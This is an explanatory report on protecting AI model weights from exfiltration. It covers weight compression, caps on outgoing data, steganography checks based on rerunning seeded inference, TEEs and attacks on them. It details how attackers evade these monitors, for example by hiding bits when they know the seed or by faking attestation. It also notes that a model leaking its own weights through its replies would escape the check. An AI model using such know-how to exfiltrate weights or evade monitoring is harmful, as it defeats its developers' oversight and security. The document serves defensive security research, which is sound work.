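They tested this on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 and 7 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets about 25% right. AQLM is a leading method for compressing models that must run in compressed form.

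| Model | Bits per weight | Method for theft | AQLM | Uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 | 70.5 |

The best result came from the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight, which lost only 1.6 points, while AQLM's version did no better than guessing. The repair took a billion training tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the number used to train the original model. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6, so the ability came from the stolen weights, not the repair.

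Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression, though Brown and colleagues call it 16-fold. The exam score also doesn't reflect all the damage. The repaired model was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, with an average error (log loss) of 3.69 versus 3.28 for the original.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits per weight and five even at three bits. Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller model, which may explain the difference. A thief could presumably do more training. These experiments show nearly lossless 14-fold compression for one very small model, which is not enough evidence to assume the same figure for a model a thousand times larger.

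Brown and colleagues suspect that large models are easier to compress, and suggest that Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion weights, might shrink 160 times, to 0.1 bits per weight. They infer this from the very low average difference between the original and compressed weights, but didn't rebuild the model and run full tests on it. A small average error doesn't guarantee a working model, and large models tend to have smaller individual weights, which could make the error look small. They haven't demonstrated an attack using 160-fold compression, but the estimate is a reason to run the experiment, and a cautious company might allow for it.

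Even 14-fold compression greatly weakens the limits that RAND proposed in 2024, because it shrinks a two-terabyte model to about 140 gigabytes. A thief who could use the whole allowance would need 17 months instead of 20 years under the SL4 limit of 5 per cent per year, and less than three months under the SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes per month. RAND's advice to allow for at least a tenfold reduction still looks sensible, and a company that follows it should calculate its cap from the compressed size.

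### Changing the weights to make theft harder

Brown and colleagues also tried three changes to the weights themselves. One was training a model to have less similar weights, which are harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 per cent harder, which hardly matters when a thief can compress the weights by a factor of ten or more.

Another defence is to keep changing the weights while the theft is in progress. Part of a language model compares words using two tables of weights, and only the product of the two affects the result. The company can multiply one table by a matrix and the other by a matching inverse, which changes the numbers in both tables but not their product. If it does this at regular intervals, pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. However, an attacker can calculate the unchanged product and use it to bring the pieces closer to a common form.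 Brown and colleagues did this for a single layer and got it working again with only tens of training steps. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder, so the defence may at least increase the work an attacker must do.

A company can watermark a model by hiding a 128-bit label in its weights that records which data centre or server a copy came from and when. Adding the label to one layer took a tenth of a second on an AI chip. The label can't stop a theft, but investigators could use it to decide where to look if the model turned up somewhere else.

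The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. A thief who used the compression method above would round away most of the detail in the weights, then train the model on about a billion tokens. Small changes to individual weights might not survive that. Brown and colleagues didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

### Compressing the replies

A company can also use compression to lower the cap without cutting off its users, by shrinking replies before they cross the boundary and expanding them on the other side. Rinberg and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested several ways to do this.

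The safest compression method reproduces every reply exactly. A small language model runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts the next token. The sender gives likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones longer codes, and the receiver uses the same predictions to decode them. An ordinary small model reduced chatbot conversations to 18 per cent of their original size. With small add-ons trained for particular subjects, such as code or creative writing, the model reduced them to 9 per cent, or 10 per cent when software had to choose the add-on from the user's question. The common compression program gzip reduced them to 77 per cent on the same measure.

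Both sides have to make identical predictions, which is hard because different chips, or even different groupings of requests on one chip, can produce tiny numerical differences. One mismatch can garble everything after it.

On competition mathematics problems, asking the model to rewrite its answers briefly reduced them to between 3 and 4 per cent of their original size, compared with about 7 per cent for compressing the full answers. Picking the most compressible of several candidates kept accuracy within a few percentage points of picking one at random. The researchers didn't measure whether the shorter explanations were clear or useful to a reader.

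Their most extreme method resembles the game of Twenty Questions. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, drafts an answer outside the boundary and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus, the large model inside, answers each with one bit, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions needn't cross the boundary, because a copy of Haiku inside can work them out. The ten bits are between 0.06 and 0.4 per cent of a full Opus answer.

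On problems that Haiku got wrong and a stronger model got right, this method corrected 23 to 72 per cent of the answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. The detailed results are less impressive than these ranges suggest. The 72 per cent comes from a set of only 12 problems, and Haiku often did nearly as well in a control experiment where it answered its own questions without Opus. On school mathematics problems, it corrected 19 per cent alone and 23 per cent with Opus. On algebra and competition mathematics, it did slightly better alone. Opus helped most in geometry, raising the rate from 28 to 37 per cent.

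The researchers also let Opus consult the correct answers, which a real service wouldn't have. Asking 100 questions instead of ten made little consistent difference. All the tests used mathematics, science or code, where an answer is right or wrong, so they offer no evidence about tasks such as giving advice or writing a story.

For now, the exact method is more useful for setting caps than the ten-bit one. It could cut the large chatbot service's output from three terabytes a day to around 300 gigabytes. That is still twice the size of a two-terabyte model compressed 14 times, so the service couldn't rely on a single overall cap. For the 5,000 employees, the same compression would reduce a year of replies from 55 gigabytes to less than six, which would allow a very tight limit.

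Rinberg and colleagues propose giving the most capable models the strictest limits and having a weaker model outside write the full replies. They warn that their methods could help an attacker fit more stolen information into each bit. A compromised server could also send pieces of the weights instead of compressed replies, so the company still needs to cap how much data can leave.

### What a cap doesn't stop

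A cap on a network connection does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a patient attacker can still steal them slowly over the network. An intruder who used just 1 per cent of a 10-gigabyte daily cap could take out a one-terabyte model, compressed to a sixteenth of its size, in 625 days. The model might be obsolete by then, but the daily volume would be so small that it would be unlikely to raise an alarm on its own. A reader's comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes hardware flaws that let one program read small amounts of another's memory, which would suit a slow theft like this. To limit such theft, the company can cap the total data sent over the model's lifetime as well as the daily amount, or look for hidden data in the model's replies.

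Encryption keys and the ideas behind a model are small enough to fit under any practical cap. A cap also can't prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains another model on the model's replies, because the company wants to let those replies out. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful if it collected roughly 10,000 or more conversations and clearly improved the other model at high-risk tasks such as coding or hacking. Ten thousand conversations of 10,000 tokens each would fill only about 400 megabytes.

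Anthropic instead tries to make the replies less useful for training. It shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, and for its Fable 5 model it has Haiku paraphrase much of the text the model writes between steps of a task. To test these defences, the company trained other models on real conversations. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. It also expects attackers to have more reason to steal the weights as it makes distillation and other misuse of its public service harder.

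## Checking that replies carry no hidden data

A company can limit most of its connections to very low data rates, but it has to let a public chatbot's replies out, and these may total terabytes a day. An intruder who controls the servers that generate the replies can hide pieces of the weights in the wording, a technique called steganography.

Steganography works in text because a sentence usually has several good continuations. A hostile program can choose among them according to the data it is sending, and an accomplice with a customer account can recover the data from the words. The reply looks normal to anyone else. A filter can catch crude attempts, such as long runs of digits, and a second language model can detect text that is too unlikely to be a normal reply, but neither stops an intruder who sticks to likely words.

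*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes having an isolated machine rerun a random sample of replies and look for tokens that an uncompromised server would not have produced. The scheme is meant mainly to help companies move from SL3 to SL4.

### Why a rerun gives almost the same reply

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. A program calculates the random numbers from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always produces the same numbers.

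Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 50 per cent, "large" 30 per cent and "huge" 20 per cent. The software can assign "big" the range from 0 to 0.5, "large" the range from 0.5 to 0.8, and "huge" the range from 0.8 to 1. If the seed produces 0.62, the next word is "large". Another common method, the Gumbel-max trick, adds a seeded random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With either method, anyone who has the model, the prompt, the settings and the seed can work out which token should come next. In this example, a server that returns "huge" instead of "large" has departed from the procedure, even though "huge" would also fit the sentence.

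In practice, reruns differ slightly even when no one has tampered with the reply, because the type of chip and the grouping of requests affect the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, a tiny change may send a token to a different set of weights.

Rounding might move the boundary between "big" and "large" from 0.5 to 0.5001. This changes the word only if the seeded number falls in that gap, so most tokens stay the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when replies were rerun with the same seed. Where a token differed, there were typically only two or three alternatives.

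A company could try to remove the differences altogether. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues) explains that the simpler way is to stop grouping requests flexibly, which makes the service much slower. The other way is to rewrite the low-level programs that run on the chips. Rinberg's scheme instead allows the differences and measures how much data an intruder could hide in them.

### From a rerun to a limit on hidden data

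The check has four steps:

1. The API server, which passes messages between customers and the model, records each prompt, reply and seed, along with the version of the model and code.
2. The verification server picks some of these records at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on them.
3. For each token in a reply, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose that token, given the seed and a little rounding noise.
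4. The security team investigates replies, accounts or machines with too many unlikely tokens.

The verification server reads the prompt and the recorded reply in one pass and calculates, at each position, which token should have come next given the recorded text before it. It doesn't generate the reply again, because a single different token would change everything after it. Reading the reply this way is typically three to ten times faster than generating it.

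Rinberg and colleagues call the estimate in the third step the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. In the example above, only "large" is plausible with a seeded number of 0.62, but both "big" and "large" are plausible with 0.50005.

To pass the check, an intruder has to choose each token from the plausible ones. A choice among *k* plausible tokens carries log₂ *k* bits, so it carries nothing if there is only one option and one bit if there are two. The sum over all positions is the most that a reply can hide, whatever the encoding method. Without any check, the intruder could choose from the whole vocabulary, and each token could carry about 16 bits.

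In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, the likelihood estimate gave about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model had scored the token before any randomness was applied. A token that fails the first test but is among, say, the model's top eight is classed as "suspicious" and can carry at most three bits. A token that fails both tests is classed as "dangerous" and is assumed to carry up to the full 16 bits.

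### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues define security through a game between two attackers and a warden, the rule for deciding whether to flag a reply.

1. The attackers, a program on the compromised server and an accomplice outside, agree on a method in advance.
2. The program receives a seed and a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights.
3. It writes a reply, using any words it likes.
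4. The warden examines the reply and the seed. If it flags the reply, the attackers lose.
5. The accomplice tries to reconstruct the string from the reply. The attackers win only if every bit is right.

A warden is (α, ε)-exfiltration secure if it flags honest replies with probability at most α and no attacker can beat blind guessing by more than ε. Blind guessing succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ.

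The main proof is a counting argument. If *S* different replies would pass the check, the accomplice can distinguish at most *S* strings, so ε is at most (*S* − 1)/2ⁿ. For example, if 1,024 replies would pass, a reply can carry no more than ten bits. An attacker who tried to send 30 bits in one reply would succeed at most about once in a million attempts.

This bound holds even if the accomplice knows the seed. If the accomplice doesn't, Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter bound under extra conditions, including a long seed and a limit on the program's search time for useful replies. About 2 per cent of positions in their experiments had more than one plausible token. With two choices at each of these, the bound is only slightly more than 0.02 bits per token. They warn that this is simplified, since an attacker might find prompts that produce many more such positions.

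### Which machines must be separate

The scheme assumes that the intruder fully controls the inference server. The intruder must not control any of the following:

- **The API server and its records.** Every reply has to pass through this server, and nobody may alter a record afterwards. It must also block any outgoing message that doesn't answer a customer's request.
- **The verification server.** It needs trusted software and its own copy of the weights, and could be almost completely air-gapped because it doesn't have to keep up with customers.
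- **The source of the seeds.** An intruder who can try many seeds can wait for one whose honest reply happens to contain the right data. A rerun would then match perfectly.
- **The choice of replies to check.** If the intruder can predict it, the data can go into the others.

Outside attackers can choose seeds under the paper's basic threat model, but not under its more detailed assumptions. A company should follow the stricter version and not let customers set seeds.

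The verification server holds another complete copy of the weights, which also needs protecting. It has little to send out, so a company could limit its output to a verdict on each reply, which would make it difficult to steal anything large through the server.

Finally, the scheme assumes that there are no side channels, such as the timing of replies. It checks only the words, which are a small part of what crosses the network. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a service that sends its replies token by token wraps each token in about 200 bytes of packaging. They designed a gateway that evens out the timing of network messages and rewrites the parts where a sender could hide data. The gateway is intended for checking compliance with future AI treaties, but a company could use the same techniques here.

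### How many replies to check

If 1 per cent of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. These sample sizes don't depend on the total traffic, so a large service can check a much smaller share of its replies than a small one.

An intruder might fill a reply entirely with data and hope that nobody checks it. At 16 bits per token, a 500-token reply holds one kilobyte, so stealing a terabyte would take a billion replies. A company that checked only one reply in a million would still check about 1,000 of them. An intruder who wants only an encryption key is much less likely to be caught, because the key fits in a single reply.

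### Results

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They gave each model 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens per reply.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5 per cent of the channel remained usable for hidden data, or roughly 0.08 bits per token (one bit every 12 tokens). If a service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, an intruder can hide at most five gigabytes in that traffic, so stealing a one-terabyte model takes over 200 days instead of about one.

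For the other three models, the paper plots the trade-off between false alarms and hidden data but gives no headline figure. The smaller models tended to leave slightly more room for hidden data. Longer prompts, of up to 12,000 tokens, weakened the check only a little in the three models tested.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for the Qwen result. The abstract of the 2026 revision has 10⁻², or 1 per cent, while the list of contributions has 10⁻² per cent, or one token in 10,000. The second is almost certainly right, because the paper plots these rates in per cent and the abstract seems to have dropped the per cent sign. At one token in 10,000, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token replies would contain a false alarm, compared with nearly all of them at 1 per cent.

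The 200-fold slowdown is also relative to an intruder who fills every reply with data, producing gibberish that a simple filter would catch. In their model of weight theft, Brown and colleagues assumed that a tenth of each reply could carry hidden data. Cutting this to 0.5 per cent is a 20-fold slowdown. However, 0.5 per cent is an upper limit, and a real attack would probably hide less.

The time also depends on how much the service sends. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain usable after this kind of check, which is close to the Qwen result. For a cluster of 200,000 AI chips running at full capacity, they calculate a total of about 40 megabits per second. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take less than three days.

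### What compression does to the 200 days

A thief can compress real weights, unlike the random string that represents them in the security game. The table combines the result for Qwen3-30B-A3B with the compression figures from Brown and colleagues, for a one-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of replies a day. Neither study tested this combination.

| Compression | Data to steal | Time without the check | Time with the check |
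|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 terabyte | 1 day | 200 days |
| 16-fold, tested on a model with 1.5 billion weights | 62.5 gigabytes | 1.5 hours | 12.5 days |
| 160-fold, estimated for a model with 70 billion weights | 6.25 gigabytes | 9 minutes | 30 hours |

A delay of 12.5 days helps only if the company notices the intruder in that time. OpenAI's agents were on the internet for eleven days in July 2026 before an alarm led anyone to discover them.

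The check is far more effective where there is less traffic. The 5,000 employees in the earlier example would receive 55 gigabytes of replies a year, of which an intruder could use 275 megabytes to carry hidden data. Even compressed to a sixteenth of its size, a two-terabyte model would take over 400 years to steal this way.

### A test that can run continuously

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens but leave open how a company should combine the scores over weeks of traffic. If the company raises an alarm at the first dangerous token, legitimate traffic will eventually trigger one, but if it waits for a lot of evidence in one reply, a patient intruder can stay below the threshold indefinitely.

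*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test that a company can read after every reply without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. The test relies on where the mismatches occur. Rounding noise mostly swaps two tokens that were nearly tied after the seeded random numbers were added, so a mismatch is more suspicious where the leading token was well ahead.

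The test checks each reply for seven events. The first is any mismatch, and the other six are mismatches where the leading token was ahead by increasingly large margins. For each model, the researchers used 125 honest replies to set the margins and another 125 to estimate how often each event happens by chance. They used a cautious upper limit for each rate.

The evidence for each event starts at 1. After each reply, the test multiplies it by

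1 + λ(A − q)

where

- A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't
- q is the upper limit on how often it happens in honest replies
- λ is the size of the bet, which the test chooses using only earlier replies

This works like a gambler betting that the event will happen more often than it should, with the evidence as the gambler's money. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a reply with the event multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without it halves the evidence. When the event happens in 10 per cent of replies, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The gambler therefore can't expect to profit from honest traffic, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into 200 is at most one in 200.

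The test averages the evidence for the seven events and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. That limits the risk of a false alarm to 0.5 per cent, however long the company keeps watching. Another 0.5 per cent allows for the chance that the 125 honest replies were misleading, which brings the total to 1 per cent.

The researchers tested two kinds of attacker on four models. An attacker without the seed can't tell which mismatches will look innocent. An attacker who knows the seed changes tokens only where candidate tokens are nearly tied. For each attack, they made 1,000 streams of 250 replies by resampling the same 250 test replies. The table shows the highest hidden data rate they tested for the attacker with the seed.

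| Model | Tokens that differ in honest reruns | Without the seed: median replies before an alarm | With the seed: hidden bits per token | With the seed: streams that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

In every stream, the test caught the attacker who lacked the seed, and it never raised an alarm on honest replies. A simpler alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token never caught this attacker, whose tokens were all among the model's most likely and so never counted as dangerous. It also went off in nearly every honest stream. This comparison is a little unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who had not recommended such a simple alarm.

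Knowing the seed helps the attacker a lot. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test detected nothing when the attacker leaked 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, if a token takes up four bytes, a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day would leak almost one gigabyte a day. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years, or a little over two months with 16-fold compression.

Keeping the seed from the attacker is therefore worth some effort. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest choosing the tokens on an isolated machine, so that a compromised inference server never has access to the random numbers. They don't assume that a seed stored on the server would stay secret. Both of their attacks also require the accomplice to receive the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. Some companies don't provide these, but a slower attack might not need them.

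### Limits

Rinberg and colleagues tested models with at most 30 billion weights, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues went only slightly higher. A frontier model may have a trillion, spread across many chips, and nobody has published how much such a model's replies vary between honest reruns. The two mixture-of-experts models in the second study had three to four times as many mismatches as the others. Four models are too few to show that the design caused this, but more mismatches in honest reruns make hidden data harder to detect.

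The verification server should also use the same kind of chips and software as the inference server. When Karvonen and colleagues mixed different types of chips, their test could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes to Qwen3-30B-A3B. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up replies by having a small model draft them, can also leave more room for hidden data, because some versions accept several different tokens at the same position.

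The company must calibrate the continuous test during a period when it knows its servers are not compromised. If the intruder is already there, the hidden data becomes part of the test's baseline. The company must also recalibrate the test if it changes its software or if customers start asking very different questions.

The check also finds ordinary faults, so it is useful even if no one tries to steal the weights. From 300 tokens of output, Karvonen and colleagues could detect almost perfectly that a model's weights had been rounded to four bits. They mention a bug at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and went unnoticed for weeks.

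A company that checks a sample of replies after sending them can't stop the hidden data it detects from leaving. The company can only slow down the account, isolate the server and investigate. It could instead hold each reply until the reply passes a check, but it would have to check every one and make customers wait.

The scheme also doesn't cover a model that leaks its own weights through its normal output. The check compares the server's output with that of a trusted copy of the same model. If the model has learned to put secret data in its replies, the copy will produce the same tokens, and the verification server will find no mismatch.

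## Protected execution inside the chip

Caps on outgoing data and checks on replies both assume that an intruder has taken over the server that runs the model and can read the weights there. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read all of the machine's memory, which has to hold the weights unencrypted while the chips use them. Computing on encrypted numbers is possible but far too slow for a large model.

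A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area in a processor. The hardware stops every program outside it from reading its memory. That includes the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this lets one company run the chip, another secure it and a third control the data. An AI company could rent a server from a cloud provider without the provider's administrators being able to read the weights on it.

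The hardware also provides attestation, a signed proof of what it is and which software it is running. When the TEE starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. Another machine can check the signature and fingerprint before it sends any secrets. A stolen administrator password is then not enough to get the key to the weights, which goes only to an approved program on genuine hardware.

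### How the weights reach the chip

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running a model this way. Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular. In the design, the weights take the following path:

1. The company encrypts the finished weights and puts them in ordinary storage. A separate key server holds the key.
2. The host, meaning the server's ordinary software, starts the TEE and loads a small program into it. This program can communicate with the outside only through one tunnel, which runs through the host.
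3. The encrypted weights arrive through the tunnel. The program also creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and the hardware includes the public key in its signed attestation.
4. The key server checks the attestation. If it comes from genuine hardware running the approved program, the key server encrypts the key to the weights with the fresh public key and sends it back. The host passes this message on but can't open it.
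5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory, runs the model on the user's request, and sends out the reply.

Users can also encrypt their requests so that only the TEE can read them, and receive encrypted replies. This encryption mainly protects users' privacy, and a company can protect its weights without it.

Most of the computation happens on AI chips, which are separate from the server's main processor, so the boundary has to include both. On a server with NVIDIA's H100 chip, a program on the main processor handles the weights and the user's text unencrypted, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). The main processor therefore needs its own TEE, which decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the AI chip.

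Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement, in which only the AI chip can obtain the key. The main processor then passes along encrypted data that it can't read, so a flaw in its TEE no longer exposes the weights. If the AI chip has no protection of its own, a company can attach it to the main processor's TEE, but the data then travels between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this version is not completely secure.

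### Ways around the boundary

The design assumes that the attacker controls the host, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker still has to break the TEE, get hostile code into it, or obtain the key some other way, which may be the easiest of the three.

If the company uses its cloud provider's key service, an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account can find the encrypted weights, change the rule for who may use the key, and decrypt the weights without breaking into the TEE. The company could run its own key server instead, but that is difficult to build securely. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require a third option, in which a TEE generates the key and never releases it. This is awkward with some current products because their TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key server would have to run continuously and keep its keys in protected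 memory.

A company with a particularly dangerous model can also keep the key server disconnected until it needs to load the weights. This should cause little inconvenience for a model in steady use, since its weights stay in the chips' memory while the service runs.

Old versions of the program inside the TEE are another danger. If the company fixes a flaw but doesn't revoke the old version's access to the key, an attacker can run the old version, which still passes attestation, and exploit the flaw. A version that runs in debugging mode is also dangerous if it can access the key, because debugging mode lets outsiders watch what happens inside the TEE.

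An attacker could also tamper with the program before the company approves it, by breaking into the machines on which engineers write or compile it. The hardware would then correctly attest that it was running the approved but hostile program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the TEE in AMD's server processors, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but doesn't prove that the code is correct. One remedy is to have two parties compile the same source code separately and compare the results. Keeping the program small also helps, because each extra software library could contain a flaw.

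The design covers only inference. If the company trains the model outside a TEE, the weights are unencrypted at first, and a forgotten backup from that time could make the rest of the system pointless. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the possibility of hiding the weights even from the company that owns them, starting when training begins, but they leave the design of such a system to others.

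Anthropic said it was researching and building this technology, and gave the security of its weights as one of its two main reasons. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open system for running language models inside TEEs, points out that the white paper is only a high-level overview, without an implementation that others could deploy. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, and OpenAI with Microsoft, to bring such protection to commercial services.

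### What the SL5 Standard requires of AI chips

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 Standard treats the host as potentially hostile to the AI chip. Its control on hardware-enforced separation, SC-49, makes the chip its own security domain. The chip controls which parts of its memory the host can read, and the host can't override this even with full administrator rights.

SC-8(1) requires encryption on every link between AI chips in a Weight Enclave, so that someone who taps a cable cannot read the data. Data that passes through the host must also stay encrypted. The chip must block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and re-encrypt the results before restoring access.

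The chip needs a secure store for its keys that the host can't reach, and an identity built in by the manufacturer. It must accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, because an attacker who could change the firmware could switch off all the other protections. Tamper protection has to cover the parts that do calculations and the memory that feeds them, since the weights are unencrypted there. The chip might respond to tampering by erasing its secrets.

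SI-7(15) requires the chip to check a signature on all code before running it. This includes the small programs that a chip runs one after another to produce a reply, such as one that multiplies two tables of numbers. But signatures can't stop a hostile host from misusing approved programs, because the host normally decides the order in which they run. For example, inference needs one program that copies data between areas of the chip's memory and another that sends out whatever is in the output area. The host could use the first to copy a piece of the weights into the output area and the second to send it out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack.

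One suggested defence is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip's own software checks that programs run in an approved sequence, and the main processor plays no part in the protection. The other is to merge many small programs into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak the weights, alone or in combination. A company can do this without the chip maker's help, but it would mean more work for its engineers.

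The draft leaves open whether either defence is practical for training, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings. That research is probably the hardest case because it is meant to take information about the model's internals out of the chip, so an approved sequence for it may look a lot like a leak.

### Current NVIDIA chips

NVIDIA's recent chips already do part of this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell chips in confidential mode encrypt both their link to the main processor and NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between AI chips. The main processor and the AI chips each provide an attestation, and an AI chip releases the session keys only after the whole chain of proofs has been verified.

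Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless identify several gaps. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a study of how to protect weights in the memory of AI chips, identifies two more. NVIDIA's protection controls who can read that memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, and its encrypted links don't extend from one rack to another.

| SL5 draft requirement | NVIDIA Blackwell in confidential mode |
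|---|---|
| The AI chip controls the host's access to its memory | Isolates the memory, but depends on a TEE in the main processor |
| Encrypted links between AI chips | Encrypts NVLink, but not the network between racks |
| The AI chip checks that all code has a valid signature | Depends on a TEE in the main processor |
| Approved programs can't combine into a leak | No mechanism against this |
| Tamper protection wherever data is in plain form | Physical attacks are outside the threat model |

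Encrypting an AI chip's memory would add a lot of overhead because the chip has to read the weights again for every step of a reply. The gap in protection between racks matters mostly for training, because one rack has enough memory to run a two-terabyte model, but large training runs use many racks. A single unprotected machine among them can expose the weights.

Jain and colleagues cite two earlier studies which found that protected execution adds about 10 to 20 per cent to latency, the time a user waits. One of the studies tested the older H100 chip, so the delay on Blackwell may be different. Jain and colleagues say this delay is why most inference still runs without such protection. For a company's most dangerous model, it seems a small drawback compared with working behind an air gap.

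### Attacks on the hardware

Since 2025, researchers have published several attacks that defeat TEEs in server processors. Three use an interposer, a small device between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts what it writes to this memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the traffic can recognise repeated values and gradually work out what they are.

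Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers changed the encrypted text with every write and resisted this kind of attack. But it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave up changing the encrypted text with every write in order to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

| Attack | Processors | What the attacker needs | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel, with older DDR4 memory | An interposer that only watches | Protected data, including attestation keys |
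| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel, with DDR4 memory | An interposer that redirects memory addresses | Read and write access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Recent Intel and AMD, with DDR5 memory | An interposer that only watches, plus control of the operating system | Attestation keys on Intel, signing keys on AMD |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD's EPYC Milan | Software only | The secret behind the processor's attestation keys |

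TEE.fail is the attack most relevant to AI. Previous work had priced the equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail*, their summary of the attack, that they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Even RAND's weakest attacker, OC1, could afford that, although few amateurs could get near a frontier company's servers.

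Researchers took attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully trustworthy. With such a key, an attacker can sign false attestations on any computer. The researchers also found that they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as their own. They then ran AI programs without any protection and still passed the checks.

This would be enough to steal a model without reading a terabyte of weights through the interposer. The attacker only needs to make an unprotected computer pass the key server's check as a TEE. The server then releases the key, which the attacker can use to decrypt a copy of the weights taken from ordinary storage. The researchers got past NVIDIA's protection by breaking Intel's, which illustrates why Thiergart and colleagues object to AI chips that depend on the main processor.

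The manufacturers don't consider this a failure of their products. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) treats such physical attacks as out of scope, as Intel had done for WireTap and Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that AMD takes the same position, and that Intel told them no software update could change how existing processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from such attacks, traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the same type of encryption and likewise concludes that the fix requires new hardware.

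### Why the chip still needs a guarded building

AMD's TEE is designed to resist software attacks by the company that houses the server, but *AMD SEV-SNP* states that users must still trust that company not to attack the chip physically. This is a serious weakness for an AI company that wants to keep a cloud provider from reading its weights, because their safety depends on the security of the provider's building and the trustworthiness of its technicians.

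The arrangement makes more sense in a company's own data centre, where the TEE protects the weights from remote intruders and from administrators who never enter the server hall, while locked doors, cameras and inspections keep interposers out. TEE.fail requires both physical access and control of the operating system, so the company should avoid giving both to the same people. A bribed technician would then need help from an administrator or from a hacker who had already taken over the host. The company also has to inspect new servers, because an attacker could install a device before delivery.

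The key server can be stricter too. Some services that rely on TEEs have started to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only listed processors. An AI company could easily list its own processors, which would make a key stolen from a server elsewhere useless, although a key stolen from a listed processor would still work.

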